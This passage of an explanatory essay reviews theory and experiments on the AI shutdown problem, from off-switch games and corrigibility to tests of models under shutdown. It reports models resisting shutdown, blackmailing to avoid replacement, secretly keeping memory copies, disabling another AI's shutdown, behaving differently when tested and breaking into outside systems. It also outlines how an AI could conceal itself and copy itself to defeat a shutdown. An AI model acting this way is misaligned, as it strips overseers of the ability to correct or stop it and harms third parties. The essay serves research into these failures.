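Waiting is still better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%, so an AI this unsure should wait even if the person is a poor judge. If the AI is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. The AI then does better to bypass the person once *e* exceeds about 9.5%. The table shows how this limit on *e* falls as the AI becomes more confident.

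| Chance the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the AI won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is certain it is doing the right thing would not let anyone who might make a mistake switch it off. Sometimes it should behave this way, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

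The AI's willingness to defer therefore depends on its uncertainty and its trust in human judgement. Both could decline as AI improves, because a more capable system may have good grounds for confidence and will see more of people's mistakes. This does no harm if the confidence is justified. But in this model, the AI would also bypass people when it is confident and wrong, which is when they most need an off switch.

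An AI with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose, so designers can't solve this problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making an AI less sure than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to wait but makes its work less valuable, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What the game leaves out

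The game has only one decision, and the AI can learn what the person wants only by seeing whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other ways to learn this might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Their model also assumed that the AI's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the AI would do under any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let an imperfectly rational person send the AI messages about what they want, sometimes at a cost. They still find that the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences, though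 this uncertainty may not be enough on its own.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and at each step the AI either acts or asks a human. Its willingness to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in doubt. This is closer to how companies train AI, but the AI will ask at the right times only if the rewards are right.

A more basic limitation is that the AI in the original game already cares only about what is good for the person. Suppose instead that it cares only about making paperclips, the usual example of a misaligned AI. It is considering an action that will certainly make 10 paperclips, but there is a 40% chance that the person would stop it if given the chance. The AI therefore expects an average of 6 paperclips if it waits for the person's decision, compared with 10 if it acts immediately. The person's decision contains no information about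 how many paperclips the action would make, so the off switch can only reduce the number this AI expects.

### Corrigibility, and why indifference isn't enough

In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors, including Yudkowsky, described an AI that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. They called it corrigible. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their definition, a corrigible AI must:

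- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as an off button, if they break;
- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Corrigibility requires more than obeying an off button. An AI that stopped whenever someone pressed the button, but did nothing when the button broke, wouldn't be corrigible. Most of the theory covers only shutdown, partly because, as *Human Control* (2023) points out, a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. The paper counts a system as shut down only if any other AIs working for it have stopped too.

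One way to make an AI accept shutdown would be to reward it for shutting down. If an AI expects to earn 10 points by carrying on, designers could give it 10 points for shutting down, and it would have no reason to prefer either option. But if it came to expect 12 points from carrying on, it would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and if it came to expect only 8, it would have a reason to get someone to switch it off. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the reward automatically so that it always matches what the AI expects to earn by carrying on.

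The AI still has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button's cable runs through a wall that the AI needs to drill, and drilling around the cable would lower its score by 0.1 points. The AI would cut the cable, because it expects the same score whether or not the button works. For the same reason, it wouldn't repair the cable if that lowered its score by 0.1 points, and it would build a helper that ignored the button if that raised its score slightly. It would fail the last two parts of the definition without any wish to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this approach made an AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

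### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) examines why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often fail to meet these requirements.

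Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The chance that someone presses it is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to stop them, and 90% if the agent tries to get them to press it. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, these options are worth 7, 9.4 and 4.6 on average, so the agent will try to stop people pressing the button. If the two values were swapped, it would try to get them to press it. An agent that ranks all its options leaves the button alone only when it values carrying on and shutting down equally.

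The second theorem shows that an AI will rarely be indifferent between a short run and a long one. For example, an AI whose job is to discover facts might run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case, which makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must then prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the AI can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

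The third theorem is about how much the agent would give up to interfere. A useful agent has to be patient enough to accept less now for more later. If the AI would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents would give up more.

These results assume that the agent has no aversion to interfering with the button. Developers could try to train one into it, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of success. An AI penalized for blocking a button might learn not to block buttons, yet still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or make a version of itself that doesn't respond. Its aversion might also be strong enough to prevent interference in training but too weak when it sees an unusually large opportunity.

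Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog likes to eat what it finds on walks, but drops it when he tells it to. An AI could likewise prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request would also give the AI evidence that something is wrong, since people are unlikely to demand an urgent shutdown without cause. Thorstad argues that the risk of human extinction depends on whether an AI would resist such a request when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe would spoil many of its own goals too. He therefore thinks the theorems support the warning only with strong further assumptions about how little the AI cares for people.

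Thorstad is right that the theorems don't supply those assumptions. But his reply depends on the AI caring at least a little about what people want, or about something that a catastrophe would ruin. An AI that cared only about paperclips would learn from an urgent request to shut down that people were about to stop it, but it would have no reason to conclude that the paperclips were in danger. Thorstad would say, fairly, that such an AI is very far from merely imperfect, but nobody knows how far training can go wrong.

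### An agent with gaps in its preferences

The second and third theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. Such an agent prefers one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Thornley calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), and formerly called it the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

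He says an agent lacks a preference between two options when it chooses between them at random. This differs from a tie, which a small improvement to either option would break. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No improvement, however large, would make a POST agent prefer a shorter run to a longer one, or the reverse.

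It would be alarming if the agent also chose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that, in practice, an agent's choices only change the odds of an early or late shutdown, and that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it prefers neither. In the same way, someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig it.

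His main example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip at the start.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the average number of paperclips from each option and resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases. The proposal is attractive because it is meant to work even if the agent's goals are wrong, a case the Off-Switch Game doesn't cover.

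The argument assumes that resisting shutdown uses up some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks it almost always will, since it takes time, energy or computing power, but he discusses some exceptions. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so he suggests having several buttons. A harder case is an agent that would take successfully resisting as evidence that it was powerful, and would therefore expect 10 more paperclips after surviving instead of two. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so the rule doesn't determine whether the agent should resist. He expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

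Another worry is that other agents could exploit gaps in a POST agent's preferences by leading it through a series of trades that left it worse off, and that it might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could make a plan and stick to it, which would avoid the loss without filling the gaps. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but his argument only requires that the agent could do it.

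### Testing the proposal

Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). They first trained simple agents to collect coins in small mazes, each with a button that delayed shutdown. An agent ran through the same maze many times, and coins were worth less whenever it chose a run length it had chosen before. Since it couldn't remember its earlier runs, its best strategy was to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it could.

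In new mazes, these agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 means choosing each length equally often. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, by 11% with one training method and 18% with another. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training mazes.

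They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Qwen gave the longer run a probability of 99.5% before training and 48.7% afterwards. A harder test offered the models a chance to delay shutdown by giving something up, as in the paperclip example, although their training had included only choices whose outcomes were certain.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
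|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training carried over to a kind of choice it hadn't covered, which is encouraging. But the theory concerns an agent that never gives anything up to delay shutdown, and 23% is well above zero. A model that faced ten such choices, with an independent 23% chance of giving something up each time, would have a 93% chance of doing so at least once. A model that always gave its most likely answer would do much better. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when it lost nothing by delaying, or even when the delay improved the result at every length, so it may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown instead of learning the intended rule.

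These were also small models answering short questions. In an earlier version of the experiment, an even smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running longer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

POST also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown. These might not share its preferences unless they were exact copies. In a discussion published with the results, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST doesn't guarantee against this. He expects that such attempts would be easy to notice, because the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them from people who might shut it down.

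### What an accommodating agent would cost

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful, and that this doesn't show up in the tests because they score an agent only on what it achieves within the length of run it chose. Suppose a maze offers one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, and pressing a button makes the run long. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins. A POST agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet still gets full marks for usefulness. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a man who thinks he is better off not paying his taxes whether or not he ends up in jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

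In reply to a similar comparison, Thornley argues that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, and that a POST agent has no preference about how long it runs. The agent is therefore consistent, but its owner may well want it to run for longer. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't usefulness in the everyday sense. Some of the loss is also deliberate, since the proposal is meant to prevent an AI from extending its own running time whenever this helps with its work.

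Thornley wants his agents to make long-term investments. For example, an agent might be able to earn its user either $1 now or $3 at the next step, if it is still running. He adds a rule under which the agent adds up what each option would earn for every possible length of time it could run, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the dollar earns $1 whether or not the agent is shut down early, for a total of 2. Investing earns nothing if it is shut down early and $3 if it isn't, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. That is sensible if early shutdown has a 1% chance, as in his example. But an agent that ignores its chance of shutdown can't plan well for it. This agent would also invest if early shutdown had a 99% chance, when investing would be worth three cents on average.

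*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which an AI tries to do what a person wants. It requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other, and argues that a safe AI needs both uncertainty and gaps in its preferences.

Others have suggested giving an AI goals that expire after a set time, or making it believe that shutdown is impossible. Another proposal is to make shutdown the AI's goal and have it do useful work to earn it, though the AI might find that misbehaving gets it shut down sooner. According to Cullen and colleagues, many of these ideas are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current systems.

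### Preferences that nobody wrote down

The agents in these models start with goals and beliefs that somebody has specified. Companies instead train a language model on an enormous number of examples and reward some of its responses. This produces a file of weights, and nobody can look up the language model's preferences in it. Even "preference" is only a summary of how the language model tends to choose. Anyone who assumes that it has complete preferences, or that it is uncertain about what people want, is therefore guessing what the training has produced.

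This makes the theorems less reliable as predictions, because a trained model's choices may be too inconsistent to meet their conditions, and it also weakens the remedies. LeCun argued in 2019 that AI would be easier to control than people because developers could modify its objective directly. Developers can retrain a language model, but they can't edit its objective directly because no single line in it states one. LeCun did foresee that part of an AI's objective would have to come from training.

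In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to estimate whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any set of goals consistent with its training. They swapped the value of shutdown with the values of other lasting states, much as Turner and colleagues had swapped rewards. If the situation offers nine such alternatives, at most about one set of goals in ten will favour shutdown.

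Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't choose at random when it comes across an unattended albino snake. Current models carry lessons over to new cases, so Thorstad's objection to counting reward schemes applies here too.

If training does carry over, its effect depends on what it rewards. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks could teach it to work around interruptions, including a shutdown. A model could also learn to stop when asked if training rewarded that, but most training probably rewards finishing far more often. Thorstad accepts that including many shutdown requests in training might make models safer, though Thornley's worry that an aversion could be too narrow or too weak would still apply.

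The Off-Switch Game has a similar problem. Developers can reward a model for asking before it acts, but the model may learn only when asking earns a reward, without treating people's answers as evidence about what is good for them. It would then have no reason to ask when it expected no reward.

Developers may be less likely to reward the wrong thing by mistake when training for POST, because they can measure exactly how long an agent ran, whereas deciding whether it manipulated someone takes judgement. Cullen and colleagues think this could make POST easier to instil than good values or a general dislike of resisting shutdown, but they haven't yet compared these approaches.

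## How do present AI systems behave when told they will be switched off?

Researchers test how AI models respond to shutdown by telling them they will be switched off and observing what they do. In tests in 2025, several leading models interfered with the shutdown or blackmailed the person responsible for it. Newer models mostly behave better in such tests, but some can also detect when they are being tested.

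### Palisade's maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known shutdown experiment in September 2025. They gave thirteen models a list of easy maths problems on a simulated computer, where a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. A model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the list. The team counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and carried on. They ran each version of the test about 1,000 times.

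In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. Thorstad, who reviews the experiment in his paper on the shutdown problem, doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a job to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

More surprisingly, some models resisted even when instructed not to. A line in the user's message asking the model to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message made clear that this applied even if the work was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% when the message added that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

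Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports very different figures, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97% after Palisade strengthened the wording of its instruction. The difference probably comes from where the instruction appeared. Palisade also tested it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and found more resistance there. This is odd because companies generally want models to give the system prompt priority over the user.

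BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week replication of Palisade's experiment using o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. Palisade later tested a robot in December 2025, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports some resistance in that test too.

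### Two orders that conflict

The main rival explanation is that the models had been given conflicting instructions, to finish the maths problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test to see what the models would do if told which instruction took priority.

They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, under which a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so let the machine shut down. Looking around the computer or trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in 1,000 runs of each version.

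| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown outranked everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after the shutdown wiped it | 100% |
| To shut down after handing in its answers | 100% |

The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each, and BlueDot Impact's replication got the same result with o4-mini in 100 runs. The DeepMind team concluded that the experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive. If a model valued its own survival, the threat of being wiped and replaced should have revealed it.

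Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which suggested another source of confusion. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a player reaches for a key and hears a voice warn that taking it will end the game. Most players would look for a way to get the key anyway. A critic compared it instead to a maths quiz. If the teacher has told pupils to let anyone who comes for their pen take it, few would hide the pen.

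Palisade answered that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", since some models resisted shutdown even with its strongest wording. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training and may teach some models to put finishing a task above following instructions carefully. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer prompts and agreed that they worked less well than its own.

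The two explanations are compatible, since ambiguous instructions create the conflict and training may determine how a model resolves it. Palisade's critics are right that better wording fixed this case, but people may have to stop an agent in a situation that nobody foresaw when writing its instructions.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is reassuring if a model resists shutdown only to finish its task. In Stuart Russell's example, a coffee-fetching robot resists shutdown for that reason. Researchers at DeepMind reply that people can limit a goal set in plain language by adding another sentence, whereas a goal that a model carried from one job to the next would be much harder to control. That distinction seems right if models keep obeying the added sentence as they become more capable.

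Thorstad adds that Palisade tested only one task, in which resisting did no harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The point about harm is good, but the one about Grok 4 is weaker, because o4-mini also resisted in nearly a quarter of runs despite an instruction in its system prompt.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails showed that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and that he was having an affair. The Decoder reported that Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when its replacement would have similar values.

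The following month, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It found misaligned behaviour across all of them, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). Most models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no goal of their own and told them their replacement would pursue exactly the same aims. The prospect of leaving a goal unfinished can't easily explain that result. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted what the emails said about the new system. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the test scenario.

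The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. Fortune (2025) reported that it left Opus 4 with two real options, blackmail or going offline, and that the testers had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Anthropic said that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. The test is still useful for finding out what Opus 4 does when its options are this limited, but the 84% can't be used to estimate how often such situations would arise.

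AI systems resist shutdown less in less dramatic settings. Fortune (2026) described a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the researchers removed language urging the model to pursue its goal. Real business prompts almost never contained such language. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest misaligned motives, at about 16%. Conversely, *Propensity Inference* (2026) found, as Anthropic had, that threats to an AI and conflicts between its goals and its instructions make unauthorised behaviour more common.

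### Why Claude blackmailed, and why it stopped

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation. The 84% figure therefore no longer describes how Claude behaves in that scenario.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of Claude using tools to do a job. They think that Claude, in an unfamiliar role, treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

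Their attempts to fix this support the explanation. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the stories did not need to be about blackmail.

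### Stopping real work in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents doing programming work and asked a model to continue from there. For example, an agent halfway through fixing a bug might receive the message "Stop now, please." Other messages announced an emergency halt, a scheduled shutdown, a failure elsewhere that needed the computers, a cancelled task or a budget that was nearly used up. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 pieces of work, for a total of 63,000 tests.

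An AI agent shouldn't obey everyone who tells it to stop, since an attacker could hide a stop request in a file. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. With this check, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming problems (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers.

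They also ran a smaller test without the signature check and another in which they planted fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the agent read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
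| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most of Fable 5's failures seem to come from doubt about who sent the request. It ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. This is also a problem, especially if the agent is guarding something, because anyone could switch it off.

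Doubt about whether a request is genuine can't explain every failure. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one test, Kimi confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another, the model took a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster. Some failures were closer to slips. In about 18% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

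These failures are milder than the ones Palisade recorded. Most of the models that failed to stop on the programming problems kept working, without refusing or touching any shutdown mechanism. The two experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but Grok 4.6's rates of 0% to 7.3% don't show the near-universal resistance that Palisade found in Grok 4, so the 97% figure shouldn't be used to describe current models. Palisade's broader finding has held up better, since some models still put the task ahead of a clear order to stop.

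Researchers who look for worse behaviour can still find it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro whose instructions told it to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began to wind it down, it saved copies of its memory files where the public could reach them. It removed the visible copy on request but secretly kept another. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so one such case is weak evidence of how often they occur. But nobody could have predicted this behaviour from Biyani and colleagues' tests, where the same model failed to stop about 1% of the time or less when it could check the signature.

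Models sometimes protect each other from shutdown as well. Fortune reported that in tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had worked well with before. The prompts hadn't stressed the importance of any goal, so Gemini doesn't appear to have done this to finish its own task.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why models resist shutdown, and more than one may be true of the same model.

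| Explanation | When a model should resist | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to complete its task | When stopping would leave work unfinished | Cancel the task, or wait until it is done |
| Its instructions are ambiguous | When it can't tell which order comes first or who sent it | State the priority and let the model verify the sender |
| It is playing a role | When the situation resembles a story or a puzzle | Keep the threat but remove the drama, or change the AI's name |
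| It has learned an aim to continue | Whenever its own operation is at stake, even with no task | Ask it to judge an upgrade, once as the current model and once as the replacement |

The most widely supported explanation is that models resist shutdown to complete their tasks. Models in the DeepMind experiment always complied once they had handed in their answers. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, cancelling the task produced the fewest failures on all three sets of work, although that message didn't include an explicit instruction to shut down. On SWE-bench Verified, failures rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of a job, and more of the models said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, Qwen's failures fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it called fewer of the requests suspicious.

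A model's stated reason for its behavior may not be the actual cause. In more than half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, the model gave no reason.

Role-play is the explanation that best fits the blackmail results, given how much stories and names affected them. But a model that plays a rebellious AI while controlling someone's email can do the same damage as one that is really rebelling.

The evidence that AI systems learn an aim to keep running is thinner. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. The models argued that switching them off would lose working relationships, accumulated knowledge and unfinished work. In one conversation that an AI judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation,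 the model argued its case but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. This shows that a model can learn something like this aim from examples written to teach it, but not that ordinary training instils one.

The upgrade test in the table comes from TBSP, a benchmark described in *Existential Indifference* (2026). The model decides whether a company should replace its current AI. If the model calls the cost of switching prohibitive when it is the AI in use, but dismisses the same cost when it is the newcomer, its own position is affecting its judgement. Concern about an unfinished task wouldn't produce that reversal.

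A more direct experiment would test whether an agent is protecting its task or itself. While an agent is booking a holiday, the operator could either cancel the holiday but leave the agent running, or shut the agent down and have another copy finish the booking. An agent that cares only about its task has reason to resist the cancellation, and one that cares only about continuing has reason to resist the shutdown. Anthropic's version with an equivalent replacement came close to this design, and most models resorted to blackmail, but the story was so dramatic that they could have been role-playing. DeepMind's models accepted being wiped and replaced, but they had an explicit instruction to do so. A fair test would use a mundane story and leave out any such instruction.

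### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real shutdown. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten shutdown tests and always complies in those, but resists 10% of the time when it believes the shutdown is real. It would resist in only 1% of the tests.

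Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, but this may be partly because it recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. That is still far below Opus 4's 84%, so the improvement was probably real, but the original score of zero overstated it.

Training can also improve a model's test score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from the test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. They warn that training on scenarios that resemble a test makes misalignment harder to detect but does little to reduce it.

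Recognising a test may sometimes make a model behave worse rather than better. Of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite DeepMind's basic instruction to allow shutdown, 89% included some speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. That suspicion may have caused the resistance. A recognisable test can therefore overstate or understate how often a model would resist shutdown in real use, so researchers can't correct for it just by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

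Models' awareness that they are being tested is a growing problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models had. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage of safety research when it tested four frontier models as coding assistants, but the two Claude models it examined for test awareness could recognise an evaluation.

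Even if models didn't recognise a test as a test, it could miss rare failures. A model that resisted shutdown 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 test runs. If people later tried to shut it down a million times, it would resist about 3,000 times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

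Studying how AI agents behave during ordinary work avoids some of the problems with staged tests, but nobody has good figures for how often real agents resist shutdown. Biyani and colleagues partly addressed these problems by building tests from real developers' sessions, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests than those built from standard programming problems. Four of the seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, stopped every time in those sessions, while Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of them.

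## What has to go right for a shutdown to work?

Even an AI that obeys every stop request will keep running until somebody sends one. Premises 4 and 5, that people would notice a dangerous AI and could then switch it off, require people to succeed at seven steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Recognise it as loss of control, and not as a bug or the work of a human hacker.
3. Locate the computers the AI is running on.
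4. Agree to act.
5. Have the legal and practical authority to act.
6. Reach every copy.
7. Keep the system off.

### How the odds multiply

If the seven steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the shutdown works is the product of their separate chances of success. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all seven succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 93% |
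| 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 80% | 21% |

For a shutdown to have a 90% chance of working, each of the seven steps would need about a 98.5% chance of success. One weak step can also greatly reduce the overall chance. If six steps had a 99% chance and the seventh had 50%, the overall chance would be 47%, about the same as if every step had a 90% chance.

The table is too pessimistic if people can try again. If they have a 48% chance of completing all seven steps in any given week, and a failed attempt does no lasting harm, they have about a 93% chance of succeeding within four weeks. The steps may also tend to succeed together, since a well-run company that is good at noticing problems is probably good at acting on them too. Its overall chance would then be higher than the product of the chances for each step.

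An AI that was working against the shutdown, perhaps just to finish its task, could conceal what it was doing, mislead the people investigating it and copy itself elsewhere. That would make several steps harder at once. If the AI lowered the chance of success at each step from 95% to 70%, the overall chance would fall from 70% to 8%. Trying again would help less, because a failed attempt would warn the AI. Delay at one step would also make later steps harder, because the AI could keep copying itself while people argued over whether to act.

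### Seven weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation tested whether AI models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
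|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
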